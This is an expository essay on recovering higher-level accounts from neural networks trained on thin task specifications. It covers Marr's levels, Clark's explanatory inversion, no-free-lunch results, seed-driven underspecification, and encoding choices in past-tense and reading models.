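# Explaining trained neural networks from a thin specification of their task

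## Describing the task first or the network first

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than from steps its builders write out. The builders collect inputs, pair them with the outputs they want, choose a measure of error, and let a general procedure adjust the numbers inside the network until the error is small. The resulting program may work very well, yet nobody, including its builders, may be able to explain how it works except by listing those numbers.

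Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to work back from a trained neural network to a description that a person can follow. At first, most of them were connectionists, who used neural networks as models of human thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, they hoped to do without formal rules of inference and sentence-like representations in the head. It is now the aim of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying the inner computations of networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

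A *thin specification* of a task states which outputs someone wants for which inputs, or supplies examples and an error measure, but leaves open how to compute the outputs. For example, it might consist of photographs labeled "cat" or "not cat" and a rule for scoring mistakes. A *higher-level account* describes a trained network in terms of variables, rules or an algorithm instead of the individual numbers inside it. Whether someone can start with only a thin specification, train a network and then extract a higher-level account from it depends a good deal on how thin the specification is and what counts as an account.

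### A network small enough to work by hand

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic design of neural networks has stayed the same since the field began. A network consists of simple *units*, each of which produces a number called its *activation*. Each link between units has a *weight*, a number that multiplies the activation passing along it. A unit adds up the weighted activations it receives and applies a fixed rule to the sum. Input units take their values from outside the network, and output units give its answer. Between them are the *hidden units*, whose roles are determined by training rather than by a designer.

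Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. Two input units represent the switches (1 for on, 0 for off). They feed two hidden units, A and B, which feed one output unit. Each hidden unit gives its sum if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. The output unit gives its sum unchanged.

Let the weights start at random values. Those into A are 0.6 from the first switch and 0.4 from the second; those into B are −0.3 and 0.8; the output unit takes 0.5 times A and 0.2 times B. Now turn on the first switch only:

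- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is positive, so A's activation is 0.6.
- B: −0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = −0.3, which is negative, so B's activation is 0.
- Output: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3.

This calculation from input to output is called a *forward pass*. The right answer was 1, so the network is wrong, which is expected because its weights are random.

A *loss function* measures how wrong the network's output is. A common choice is the square of the gap between the output and the target, here (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. *Gradient descent* calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, which is the slope for that weight, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the weight from A to the output, the slope is 2 × (0.3 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.84, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.584. That change alone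 raises the output to about 0.35 and cuts the loss to about 0.42. The weight from B to the output does not change, because B's activation was 0 and so its weight had no effect on the output. In practice, all the weights are updated at once. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) describes backpropagation, the algorithm that makes this practical by computing the slopes for all the weights together, even in very large networks.

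Each hidden unit also has a bias, an adjustable constant that the example has so far left at zero. After many rounds over the four possible switch settings, training might, for example, set all four weights into A and B to 1, set B's bias to −1, and make the output A minus twice B. With both switches off, A, B and the output are all 0. With one on, A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. With both on, A is 2, B is 1 and the output is 0.

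One can describe that network by listing its six weights and two biases. A higher-level description is that A counts the switches that are on, B registers when both are on, and the output is the count, minus two when B registers. Anybody can find this second description by looking at the weights of such a small network for a minute, but modern networks have billions of weights, and looking at them reveals little.

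The switch task is also unusual because it has only four possible cases. A network for recognizing cats has to do well on photographs it wasn't trained on. Good performance on new inputs is called *generalization*, and builders measure it by testing the network on examples held back from training. Generalization also matters for explanation, since a network that had only stored its training examples would have no method worth describing beyond the list of those examples.

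### Marr's order: the task comes first

The usual framework for describing a system at different levels comes from David Marr, a vision neuroscientist and the author of *Vision* (1982). Marr held that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) explains them using Marr's own example, a cash register.

The *computational* level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds, so its theory at this level is the theory of addition, which includes laws such as that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the items does not affect the total. The *algorithmic* level covers how the device represents numbers and what procedure it follows. It might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first, and carry whenever a column exceeds 9. The *implementational* level covers the physical parts,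 which could be notched metal wheels or electronic circuits. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the machine, even though the two have nothing physical in common.

Marr's computational level covers why a system computes a function as well as what it computes. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators attend only to the "what". Their example is a group of brainstem cells that helps to move the eyes. These cells receive signals about eye velocity and put out signals about eye position. Position is the integral of velocity over time, which is a fact about eyes and not about neurons, and it explains why a system with this job should compute an integral and not, for instance, a product. A thin specification would supply only pairs of velocities and positions, without this explanation.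 It is therefore a good deal less than a computational-level theory in Marr's sense, although both concern the task and neither describes the mechanism.

Marr advised researchers to begin at the top, with the problem. He thought they would then understand the algorithm more readily than if they had started by examining the hardware. The eye-movement case followed this order. Recordings showed that the cells turned velocity signals into position signals, and theorists, who knew how velocity and position relate, quickly concluded that the cells integrate. Bechtel and Shagrir also relay a thought experiment from defenders of this approach, about a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols on its keys. Someone who realizes that the calculator adds is much more likely to work out its algorithm than someone who studies the algorithm in the hope of discovering that it adds.

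McClamrock argues that one needs some idea of a system's function before one can tell which parts of its structure to look at. Any complex system has far more detail than an explanation can use, and the striking details may be the wrong ones. For example, a person who thought the heart was a device for making noise would measure the resonant frequency of its chambers.

That is a strong argument for knowing *something* about the task. It is less clear how much one has to know, and for many tasks nobody has supplied what Marr wanted. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic in expecting the environment always to give such clear hints. According to *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), many of the successes of working down from the task involve simple, well-defined algorithms, such as keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements, while vision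 and language have not been characterized as precisely. We have a theory of addition but no theory of what makes a photograph a photograph of a cat, or at least none from which one could derive a program.

### Clark's reversal: the network comes first

In 1990 the philosopher Andy Clark proposed that connectionists reverse Marr's order, and that they were right to. The philosopher John Sutton summarises the approach in a chapter of *Perspectives on Cognitive Science* (1995), edited by Slezak, Caelli and Richard Clark. The researcher begins with only a general specification of the task, then uses a learning procedure to train a network from random weights until it performs well. The researcher now has a working system but no explanation of it, since giving all its weights and the equations that govern its activity describes it exactly but unhelpfully. The researcher then works upwards, for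 example by deliberately damaging parts of the network to see what goes wrong, or by using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups inputs that cause similar activations.

Clark called this "explanatory inversion" and also "Marr-through-the-looking-glass". Green (1994), reviewing Clark's later book *Associative Engines*, contrasts it with Noam Chomsky's linguistics, where the theorist starts from abstract principles of grammar and then looks for mechanisms, first computational and then biological, that could implement them. The connectionist attends only to the surface phenomena, goes straight to the lowest level by getting a network to reproduce them, and then looks for abstract principles that describe what the network does.

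Learning does not by itself force analysis to wait until after training. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) recalls a learner that starts with a stock of concepts such as GREEN, SQUARE and ROUND and a few ways of combining them, and tests the combinations against examples. If it ends up with "green and square, or round and not yellow", it has produced its own higher-level account, in a vocabulary that its designer wrote. The networks that Clark had in mind, such as the text-pronouncing network NETtalk, learn "from scratch", beginning with random weights that provide no such vocabulary. Somebody must therefore examine the finished network to find what concepts it has, if any.

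Clark welcomed the inversion because he worried that theorists project "conscious, sentential thought" (quoted in Sutton's chapter) onto models of unconscious processing. People explain how they do something in sentences, and those sentences tend to state rules. For example, a reader who pronounces "gave" correctly can cite the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, and a theorist who starts from the task will be tempted to write that rule into the model. But the reader also pronounces "have" correctly, and it is not obvious that the rule plays any part in either case. If the task organizes the network through training, the theorist does not have to guess the organization beforehand, and so has less chance to base it on English grammar or logic.

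French and Thomas (2015) argue that the same kind of pronunciation rule could emerge in a cognitive system without anyone building it in, and they note that Marr's scheme explains very little about how an algorithmic level might emerge from a level of neurons. The inversion allows for this kind of emergence, and some later successes also support it. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* cites networks whose algorithms differ sharply from the classical models, including one that does clock-style arithmetic using waves, a method that a person would be unlikely to have written down in advance.

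However, Clark's argument protects only the early stages from bias. At the end, a person has to look at the clusters and put into words what the items in each have in common. A theorist who would have put a rule about final "e" into the model at the start may be just as ready to see that rule in the diagram. The inversion is an improvement because it delays the bias until there is a finished network to check it against, but it does not remove the bias.

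Green raises a different doubt, asking why we should assume, before any evidence, that the bottom level is connectionist. This is a fair complaint about a theory of the human mind, since a network could match human behaviour and work nothing like a brain. It is much weaker when the thing to explain is an artificial network, because people built the network and already know that its bottom level is connectionist.

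### Competence models and classes of algorithms

In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, Clark (1990) hoped to arrive at the end at a *competence model*, a description of the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. The notion is close to Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know of their language and how they perform on a given occasion. A competence model specifies more than which function the system computes, but it leaves out the details of any one algorithm. It describes an *equivalence class* of algorithms, a set of procedures that count as the same for the purpose at hand because they share the properties that matter.

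For addition, the function specifies only the answers, such as that 47 and 38 make 85. A complete algorithm specifies every detail, including the numerals used and where the carry goes. An intermediate description could specify that the adder works column by column and passes a carry from each column to the next. Pencil-and-paper addition and a simple binary circuit both fit this description, but counting up from 47 and looking up the answer in a table do not, even though they also give 85. The methods that fit share properties that a psychologist could look for, such as taking longer to add longer numbers.

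Classical cognitive science expected a system to perform as it does because it knows the competence theory, explicitly or tacitly. Connectionists broke with this expectation, and Clark distinguished two ways of doing so. In the "Newtonian" account, which he credits to the connectionist Paul Smolensky, the classical theory correctly describes an idealized part of the network's behaviour, much as Newton's mechanics holds well enough under ordinary conditions, but that behaviour does not result from the network containing the theory. In the "rogue" account, one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, really does embody the knowledge that the theory sets out. The difference matters to anyone who infers a rule from a trained network, because the rule could be either a fair summary of what the network does or part of how the network does it, and the outputs alone may not show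 which.

Equivalence classes also give cluster analysis its point. Networks that begin from different random weights can finish with entirely different weights and yet have identical cluster analyses. A weight-by-weight description would treat such networks as unrelated. The clusters bring out what they share, and Clark thought a grouping of this kind legitimate as long as it was interesting and useful. (Sutton thought usefulness too weak a test.)

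### What the reversal leaves open

Researchers still work in this order. *AutoHebb (2026)* gives a four-step recipe for recovering an algorithm from a network that keeps changing some of its own weights while it runs. First, the researchers retrain with simpler and simpler designs until they have the simplest network that can still do the task. Second, they record its hidden activity. Third, they look for components that they can replace with an idealized version without altering the behaviour. Fourth, they analyse the idealized network and write out its algorithm mathematically. Clark would have recognized this procedure, except that in some cases the researchers imposed the idealization as a fixed constraint and trained again, so they partly shaped the network to be explainable before explaining it.

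Only the network's weights start out random, and its designers make other choices before training, so the specification is less thin than it may seem. Rothschild says that today's networks begin with virtually no information about their tasks, and that a connectionist, unlike someone building a Bayesian model, need not write down a space of hypotheses in advance. But even for the two switches, somebody decided that "on" would be 1 and "off" 0, that there would be two hidden units rather than twenty, and what rule those units would apply. In larger projects, the task itself may need a good deal of invention before a network can learn it. Rothschild explains that the builders of an image generator add known amounts of random noise to real pictures and train the network to predict the noise. The network can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it bit by bit. "Predict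 the noise" is a thin specification, but arriving at it took a lot of thought about pictures. If choices like these already settle much of the solution, an analyst who later finds structure in the network may be finding what the designers put there.

The other difficulty comes at the end of the process. Chirimuuta observes that model builders know a great deal about the architecture and workings of their networks but often still cannot tell how a network reaches its answers, so having all the numbers is not enough. A higher-level account is supposed to fill that gap, but Griffiths and colleagues warn that a system can behave in accordance with logic or some other set of rules because the rules describe the *problem* correctly, while the mechanism only approximates them by other means. Stich accepts that random weights represent nothing, but asks what in the trained network does represent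 something, and when in training it began to. Without an answer, calling a cluster of activations "the vowels" may be convenient for the analyst without explaining anything the network does.

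## What a task description leaves undecided

A thin specification does not determine the right outputs for inputs outside its examples. It also does not determine how to compute the outputs, and even a complete list of inputs and outputs would leave that open. In the two-switch task, the training data covered all four settings, so only the method was open. For nearly every task of practical interest, some of the right outputs are open too. The distinction matters because testing a network on new inputs can show that it gives wrong answers but may not show how it computes the right ones.

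### From examples to a function

A *function* assigns an output to every possible input. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no facts: whether it is hot, is brightly coloured and reeks. These facts distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A function labels each kind tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions.

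Suppose the training data cover every bowl except 110 and 111, and none of those six bowls is tasty. Four functions fit the data perfectly:

- No bowl is tasty.
- A bowl is tasty only if it is hot, bright and reeking.
- A bowl is tasty only if it is hot, bright and not reeking.
- A bowl is tasty whenever it is hot and bright.

The first may look the most sensible, but nothing in the six examples supports it over the other three.

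For any yes-or-no task, the number of functions that fit the training examples is 2 to the power of the number of unseen inputs. Each new example halves that number, but at least two functions fit until the examples include every input. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. After 64 examples, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, so a set of labeled cat photographs leaves the answer undecided for almost all possible inputs.

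### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer proved the first *no-free-lunch theorems* for learning from examples. In the oatmeal example, any of the four functions could be the true one. Whichever function a learner outputs, it matches the true function on both unseen bowls in one of the four cases, on one bowl in two cases, and on neither in the remaining case. If the four cases are equally likely, the learner's expected error on the unseen bowls is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

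Every learning algorithm has the same expected error on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible functions with equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a version of this result in one line in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. When all functions are equally likely, the label of an unseen input is independent of the labels in the training data, so a learner can't use those labels to predict it. With *k* possible labels, the expected error is (*k* − 1)/*k*.

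The conclusion that no learning method is better than any other follows only if all functions are equally likely. On that assumption, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that weighting all functions equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They conclude, more modestly, that no procedure that works from data alone succeeds in every possible situation, and that every such procedure has an *inductive bias*, which makes it prefer one solution over others that fit its training data equally well.

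A learner needs such a bias because it has to classify bowls 110 and 111, and the six examples don't determine how. When Mingard and colleagues had a learner pick at random among the seven-bit functions that fit its examples, it did no better than chance. Neural networks did much better when the function to be learned was simple. The researchers also drew random weights 100 million times, and simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, which shows that the networks lean towards simple functions before any training.

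How strongly networks favor simple functions depends on details that no task description mentions. Mingard and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, one with more widely spread random starting weights. The network with the wider spread had a weaker bias towards simplicity and generalized much worse on simple functions. On very complex functions, both did badly. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces the bias to the rule that the hidden units apply, the same one as in the two-switch network. The rule suits image recognition, but the paper identifies other tasks, including some with tabular data, where a bias towards more complex functions works better.

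Even a suitable bias can fail if the examples are badly chosen. Lattimore and Hutter consider strings of four bits where the right answer is the first bit. If a learner sees only the eight strings starting with 0, every answer it sees is 0. The simplest function that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If someone had tossed a coin for each string to decide whether to include it, the learner would very likely have found the right function.

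### From a function to a procedure

Now suppose that the function is completely fixed, as it is for multiplication. Pupils learn to multiply 13 by 24 digit by digit: 4 × 13 is 52, 20 × 13 is 260, and the total is 312. Pocket calculators, according to Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, use a method called multiplication *à la russe*. It repeatedly halves one number, dropping any remainder, and doubles the other:

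| Halve | Double | Keep the doubled number? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24 | Yes, 13 is odd |
| 6 | 48 | No, 6 is even |
| 3 | 96 | Yes, 3 is odd |
| 1 | 192 | Yes, 1 is odd |

The kept numbers add up to 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. The method suits digital circuits because they can halve or double a binary number just by shifting its digits one place.

Berkeley adopts two terms for such cases from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also compute those outputs by the same procedure. The pupil and the calculator are only weakly equivalent, so studying a calculator would be a poor way to find out how people multiply.

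Strongly equivalent systems should also share behaviour that nobody designed into them, and this behaviour sometimes reveals which procedure a system uses. Multiplying by 1,000 is easy on paper, because one adds three zeros, but halving 1,000 down to 1 takes ten rows. Someone could tell the methods apart just by timing the work. Timing is much less useful for a network like the one in the two-switch example, which performs the same sums whatever its input, so researchers have to rely on its errors and on what they can measure inside it.

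Berkeley accepts that, in principle, a task has intractably many possible procedures, but suggests that some mental tasks may have only a few, or even just one. In 1995, Berkeley and colleagues analysed a network that had learned to judge whether simple arguments were valid, and found that many of its "rules" closely resembled those of textbook logic. There may be no other way to judge validity, but this result comes from one network on one set of problems. Even a task as well defined as multiplication has at least two good methods.

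Networks that perform the same task can also differ internally. Suppose a network has to multiply its input by 6, using one hidden unit that passes on its sum unchanged. Weights of 2 and then 3 will work, and so will 1 and then 6. For an input of 5, the hidden activation is 10 in the first network and 5 in the second, though both output 30. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, and different functions with similar ones. Networks that withstand small random changes to their weights have much less of this freedom.

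Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that two networks do the same thing. Different activations need not mean different procedures either. The two networks that multiply by 6 both scale a number up in two steps, and Clark would probably have put them in the same equivalence class. (Even a single network may fit several explanations, which is a separate problem.)

### Equal scores, different behaviour

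Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* how much a test on these examples can miss. They called a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

One example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both a β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days and a β of 0.6 with a *D* of 2.5 days. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 6% with the second.

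For their main test on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their *random seed*, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator and so determines, for example, the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation rose to only 0.3 points.

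The 50 copies went wrong to different degrees. Misleading training photographs alone should have made them all go wrong in the same way, so the photographs and the error measure must not have fully determined the copies' behavior, and the seed must have determined the rest.

Scores on pixelated photographs don't show what the copies do differently. An experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this, because its two main outcomes match two explicit rules. The experiment trained small language models to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every question in the training data: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The rules disagree about "The dog that can swim will bark", which only the main-clause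 rule turns into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" On test sentences like this, a model that follows the main-clause rule scores 100% and one that follows the first-auxiliary rule scores 0%.

The training data also contained other sentences with structures that encouraged one rule or the other. The researchers trained 80 models on each mixture, each with a different random seed. When 10% of these other sentences encouraged the main-clause rule, some models scored about 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all of these sentences encouraged that rule, some models scored 0%. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) had already linked inconsistent results on this task to competition between the two rules.

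This is a difficulty for explanatory inversion, which is supposed to yield an understanding of the *task*. Someone could study one of these models and correctly conclude that it moves the main-clause verb, but the same conclusion could be wrong for a model trained on the same sentences with a different seed.

Networks can differ in these ways even when they start from identical weights. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) gave a speech-recognition model further training six times from the same weights. The six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings like those in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. The model with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on the second. The differences most likely came from the order of the training examples. Using a larger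 and more varied training set reduced the random seed's effect on how unequally the model performed across groups of speakers, but did not eliminate it.

Larger models seem to vary less from one random seed to another. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models of several sizes, with ten seeds for each, on continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all ten did at 160 million weights, as did all ten at 410 million. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models' predictions diverge early in training and that only those of larger models later converge again. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty training runs and found them highly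 consistent, apart from some outliers.

Two models can agree on nearly all ordinary text and still disagree on the rare sentences where two rules give different answers. In the question experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that most three-layer models scored around 70%, applying neither rule reliably. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models were individually more consistent, but they did not all learn the same rule.

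A better-suited bias can also reduce the variation. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the design behind most current language models, on small algorithmic tasks such as addition. On some tasks, results varied widely from seed to seed, but the variation disappeared when the researchers replaced the units' fixed rules with rules optimized for the task. On other tasks, many of the new designs did worse than the standard one.

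### What settles the rest

A task description does constrain the result, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, even use the objective of predicting the next word to anticipate some of a language model's errors. In practice, the following settle what the description leaves open, both about the function and about the procedure:

- The encoding turns the things a task is about into numbers. Transformers learn addition more easily, as Teney and colleagues note, when the digits come in reverse order, which puts the units first, where carrying starts.
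- The architecture determines how many units there are, how they connect and what rule each applies to its sum.
- The data include some cases and leave out others, and the proportions matter as well as the number.
- The training procedure includes the size of each step, the order of the examples and the point at which training stops.
- The random starting weights give each run a different place to begin. Builders choose how widely to spread them but leave the individual values to chance.

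## How input and output encoding builds in assumptions

Somebody has to choose how to encode verbs or positions in a room as numbers before a network can be trained on them. The encoding determines which inputs resemble one another before training starts, and so what the network will carry over from one example to another. The longest argument about encoding concerns a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986 to produce the past tenses of English verbs.

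### How a verb became a pattern of units

The thin specification consisted of pairs such as "walk" and "walked" or "go" and "went", given by sound, and a procedure for correcting wrong outputs. The network's input units were connected directly to its output units, with no hidden units between them. After about 200 passes through 420 verbs, it made almost no errors on them and could produce past tenses for verbs outside its training set. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children do not need to work out any rules to learn the past tense.

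A word is an ordered string of sounds, but a set of units that are either on or off has no order. Rumelhart and McClelland dealt with this in four steps:

1. They split each word into overlapping triples of sounds, with # for the edge of the word. "Came" has three sounds, k, a long a (written A) and m, so it becomes #kA, kAm and Am#. The triples fit together in only one way, so they preserve the order.
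2. One unit for every possible triple would have required over 40,000 units at each end and about two billion connections. They therefore described each sound by four properties.
3. They let each unit stand for a triple of properties, one from each sound.
4. They "blurred" the result by also turning on most of the units that differed from the correct ones in the first or last property.

The properties of the three sounds in "came" are:

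| | k | A | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | interrupted consonant | vowel | interrupted consonant |
| Subtype | stop | low | nasal |
| Place in the mouth | back | front | front |
| Voicing or length | unvoiced | long | voiced |

A unit's first and last properties come from the same row, and its middle property can come from any row. The triple kAm therefore turns on 4 × 4 = 16 units, including "unvoiced, vowel, voiced" and "stop, long, nasal". The network had 460 input units, 460 output units and 211,600 connections.

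The encoding scheme determines which verbs count as similar. "Came" and "bid" both activate the unit for a vowel between two interrupted consonants, so what the network learns about that unit from one verb affects the other. "Slit" and "silt" contain the same four sounds but share no triple.

### The case against the encoding

Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) argued that the crucial step in the network's design was "the first one: coding the data". Their example is a made-up verb, "to Bach". English speakers know that its past tense would end in a t sound, as in "walked", rather than a d sound, as in "jogged", even though no English word contains the final sound of "Bach". They know this because that sound is unvoiced, and regular verbs take t after unvoiced sounds (other than t itself). A network with one unit per triple could not make this generalization, because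 the triple would never have appeared in its training data. Rumelhart and McClelland's network had a chance of making it because their second step marked every consonant as voiced or unvoiced, which put the distinction that the regular pattern depends on into the input.

Lachter and Bever's main criticism, in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning* (1988), was that the new connectionist models had rule-based linguistic representations built in, or else arbitrary devices that made them mimic the effect of rules. Blurring is a good example, because nothing in the theory of neural networks required it. According to Pinker and Prince, it helped because neighbouring sounds in a word often affect each other while sounds two places apart seldom do, and blurring one end of a triple leaves a neighbouring pair intact.

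Pinker and Prince also thought that much of the built-in structure was wrong. Oykangand, an Australian language, distinguishes *albal* ("straight") from *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"), but both words break into the same five triples, so the network could not learn to tell them apart. "Ring" and "wring" sound alike but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", so a network that receives only sounds cannot get both right. The encoding also made some unnatural patterns easy. No known language forms words by reversing them, as in turning "pit" into "tip", but this is no harder for the network than copying a word, because it only requires connecting each triple to its mirror image.

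The encoding can be accused of containing both too much linguistics and the wrong linguistics, because the properties of sounds came from phonology, while the triples were a way around the lack of order. Neither fact had to be discovered by inspecting the 211,600 weights. Pinker and Prince could state the linguistic theory implicit in the network mostly by reading the network's design. That theory included the assumption that past tenses come directly from the sound of the stem. Part of a higher-level account was thus available before training, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to get the whole account from the trained network.

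### The connectionist reply and later encodings

Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that their code was good enough for the past tenses of about 500 common verbs. In *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) defend the code as a deliberate simplification, since a model has to simplify some things to examine others. They think the critics treated an early demonstration as the upper limit of the whole approach. They agree that the task and the input and output representations were specific to language, but say that everything between input and output was general-purpose. They add that a true blank slate would also be "an inert slate". Their defence is reasonable, but in making it they concede that some of the structure came from the designers.

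The better reply was to change the encoding and test the result. MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, revised the verb model to answer both critiques. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, list this model among several that replaced the triples with a fixed-size template, which has a unit for each possible sound at each position. Templates keep the order of sounds but limit the length of words, and one series of experiments used only invented words of three syllables. Other models took a verb's meaning as input, with one unit for each word. These models could not generalize to new verbs, because the unit for a new word contains no information about how the word sounds.

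Kirov and Cotterell trained a network that reads a word one sound at a time and writes its past tense the same way. Each sound enters as an arbitrary symbol, which the network learns to represent with 300 numbers. The input doesn't specify which sounds are voiced. On verbs kept out of training, the network got 98.9% of regular past tenses and 28.6% of irregular ones right. Its only errors on the irregular verbs were regular forms like "throwed", and people also tend to treat unfamiliar verbs as regular. For comparison, they cite Pinker and Prince's estimate that the 1986 network got about 67% of verbs right.

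That is strong evidence that a network can learn the regular pattern without built-in voicing, but it does not isolate the effect of the encoding, because the newer network also had a different architecture and many more verbs to learn from. The input was also still a phonetic transcription, so people had already decided which noises count as the same sound.

It also doesn't settle the original argument about rules. Pinker and Ullman (2002), in *The past and future of the past tense*, hold that people store irregular forms in memory and can compute regular ones with a rule. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, reply that a single system handles both, and that the regular ending is sensitive to a verb's sound and meaning in ways a uniform rule would not be. Each side has good examples. People readily give "ploamphed" as the past tense of "ploamph",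 which resembles no verb they know. But in a 1958 experiment that Seidenberg and Plaut describe, half of adults' answers for the past tense of the invented verb "bing" were "bang" or "bung". Kirov and Cotterell got a better model with a sparser encoding, but no higher-level account of how it works. They decline to say whether their network has one route or two, because its internal computations remain opaque.

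Encoding can still matter a lot in current architectures. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) describes transformers trained on a Spanish pattern in which "I put" (*pongo*) shares its stem with all the subjunctive forms (*ponga*, *pongas*) but not with the other indicative forms (*pones*, *pone*). The input included grammatical tags such as "first person singular indicative". In some models, each tag had a numbered position in the sequence, as letters do. In others, all tags had the same position, on the theory that a tag means the same thing wherever it appears.

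When only a tenth of the training verbs followed the pattern, which is close to the real proportion in Spanish, models with fixed tag positions got 68–70% of all forms right, while the two with numbered positions got 53% and 59%. When nine tenths followed it, all five models scored 81–83%, so enough examples made up for the less suitable encoding. With invented verbs, however, none of the models behaved like Spanish speakers, who preferred to extend the special stem to the "I" form of the indicative. The models with fixed tag positions extended it among the subjunctive forms but not to that "I" form.

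### Reading aloud

Encoding words as triples caused similar trouble in a model of reading. In 1989, Mark Seidenberg and McClelland trained a network to pronounce written English words of one syllable, using a version of the 1986 encoding for both letters and sounds. It learned regular words like "gave" and exceptions like "have", but did much worse than skilled readers on made-up words like "mave". Critics took this as evidence that reading needs two mechanisms, one that applies spelling rules and another that stores whole words.

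Plaut and McClelland (1993), in *Generalization with Componential Attractors*, suspected that the representation was partly to blame. They divided each syllable into an opening group of consonants, a vowel and a closing group of consonants, with separate units for each part. Using a unit for each letter in each position would not have helped, because a network would have to learn separately what a letter does in every position. Order within a group hardly needs encoding, because if s, t and r all open an English syllable, they must come in the order "str". Three extra units handled the exceptions, such as "lapse" and "clasp", where p and s can come in either order. Spellings like "th" that stand for one sound had their own units. The scheme used 108 units for spelling and 57 for sound.

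The new network correctly pronounced 99.7% of its roughly 3,000 training words. On made-up words, it came close to people:

| Made-up words | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Based on regular words ("hean", from "dean") | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| Mixed list, with some odd spellings ("jinje") | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| Based on exceptions ("heaf", from "deaf") | 69.8% | 78.3% |

The last row overstates both error rates, because it counts only the pronunciation that follows the standard rules as correct. "Grook" could rhyme with "spook", but most words in "-ook" rhyme with "took". If any pronunciation found in a real word with the same ending is accepted, the network was wrong on 4.7% of that list and people on 4.1%.

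The comparison with the 1989 network doesn't isolate the effect of encoding, because Plaut and McClelland also let activity pass back and forth between units until it settled. Their analysis of the trained network is more informative. They weakened the input from one part of a word's spelling until some part of its pronunciation went wrong. In regular words, the opening letters affected only the opening sounds, and the vowel and closing letters were almost as independent. In exceptions, the vowel sound depended on the whole spelling.

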